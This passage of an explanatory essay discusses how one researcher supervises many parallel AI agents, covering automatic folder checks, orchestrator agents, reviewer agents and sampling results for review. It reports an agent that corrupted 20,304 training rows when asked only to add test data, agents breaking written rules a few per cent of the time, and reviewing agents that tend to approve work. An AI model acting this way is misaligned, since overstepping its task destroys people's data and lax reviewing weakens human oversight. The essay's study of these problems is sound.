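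Each agent worked in its own folder, and automatic checks rejected almost any change outside it. The team introduced this rule after an agent that should have added 2,244 rows of test data instead recalculated existing data and corrupted 20,304 rows used for training. Written instructions had not been enough, because agents broke such rules a few per cent of the time, which adds up over thousands of runs. With the checks in place, the other two projects had 305 merges, and no conflict reached the main version. The checks and other administrative scripts took only about 1% of the running time in the project where the team measured it.

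The agents could not judge whether an experiment made sense. At one stage in the competition, the system's prediction error fell to 0.609, which was implausibly low. The team traced this to four datasets that contained information about the answers the system was supposed to predict. Without them, the error was 0.802. The software's records helped people find the cause within minutes, but someone first had to doubt a result that looked like a breakthrough.

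The peak of 12 agents also overstates how much work was usually going on. In a 74-day project on the meanings of words, agents completed 167 tasks, or just over two a day. The team did not repeat any project with fewer agents, so the speedup from working in parallel is unknown. The software is designed for only one person to be in charge. Two people choosing tasks at once could duplicate each other's work, which is the coordination problem that having one researcher direct the agents was supposed to avoid.

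### Putting an agent in charge

An orchestrator agent could take over much of the supervision, including the briefings and queries. Software for this already exists. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a workflow in Claude Code can run up to 16 agents at once by default, and only the final answer appears in the user's conversation.

How far this raises fan-out depends on what the researcher stops doing. Suppose the researcher spends four of the ten minutes of attention on briefing agents and answering their queries, and six on checking results. An orchestrator that handled only the briefing and queries would raise fan-out from 5 to 7.7. If the researcher also checked only one result in four, the average attention time would fall to 1.5 minutes and fan-out would rise to almost 28. Most of the increase would come from accepting results that no person had checked.

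Agents do not yet manage other agents reliably. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a main agent that had to rebuild a program. It assigned 17 subagents to study how the original behaved, but none to write the new one. In another attempt at the same task, a different main agent kept starting investigations until the deadline, when the unfinished subagents stopped without returning their results. A researcher who looked only at the number of active agents would have thought both projects were going well.

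Even when subagents help, they may mainly save time. In tests for *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent that could use subagents made progress sooner than a single agent starting afresh on the same code, but achieved no more for the same cost. That could still be worthwhile for a research group in a hurry.

With an orchestrator, the researcher also receives details secondhand. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that an orchestrator can become an information bottleneck, because it has to recognise when one agent's finding matters to another. Important details are often lost after several handoffs. Adding an agent to check the results helps only if it has clear criteria. If it is told only to check whether the work is good, it will tend to approve it. In research, deciding on those criteria may be the hard part.

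Some supervision seems easy to delegate. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, recommends that agents submit a plan before they write code, and gives an example in which the lead agent rejected a plan because it omitted a necessary database change. Osmani also suggests one reviewing agent for every three or four that write code, so that the lead sees only work that has passed review. These recommendations come from practice rather than a controlled comparison, but they would save the researcher from having to catch many simple mistakes.

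The researcher still has to know enough to direct the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's work has to keep track of its goals, plan, current state and past actions while judging each decision as an expert. An orchestrator can record all of this except the expert judgement, and summarise it on request. Expert judgement is harder to replace, although the person may not need to be a leading specialist. In Anthropic's Claude Code sessions, users whom a classifier rated as novices at the task achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. A working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit of expertise.

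Philippov and colleagues leave the choice of hypotheses to a person, partly because a 2025 estimate found that the best model then tested could complete roughly hour-long tasks half the time. That argument is out of date, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But someone had to define those tasks, and being able to finish a task doesn't mean being able to judge whether it was the right one.

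A researcher who cannot check everything could check a random sample. Suppose an orchestrator approves 40 results in a day, and the researcher examines five of them thoroughly. If 12 of the 40 are wrong, the sample has an 85% chance of including at least one of them. If only four are wrong, the chance is 43%, and the researcher might still miss the error when examining a faulty result. Sampling can help the researcher notice a widespread problem with the agents' work, but it is a poor way to find the one faulty result that determines the next month's work. For a result that important, the researcher needs to understand how the agents got from the data to the conclusion, and what they would have found if the conclusion were false.
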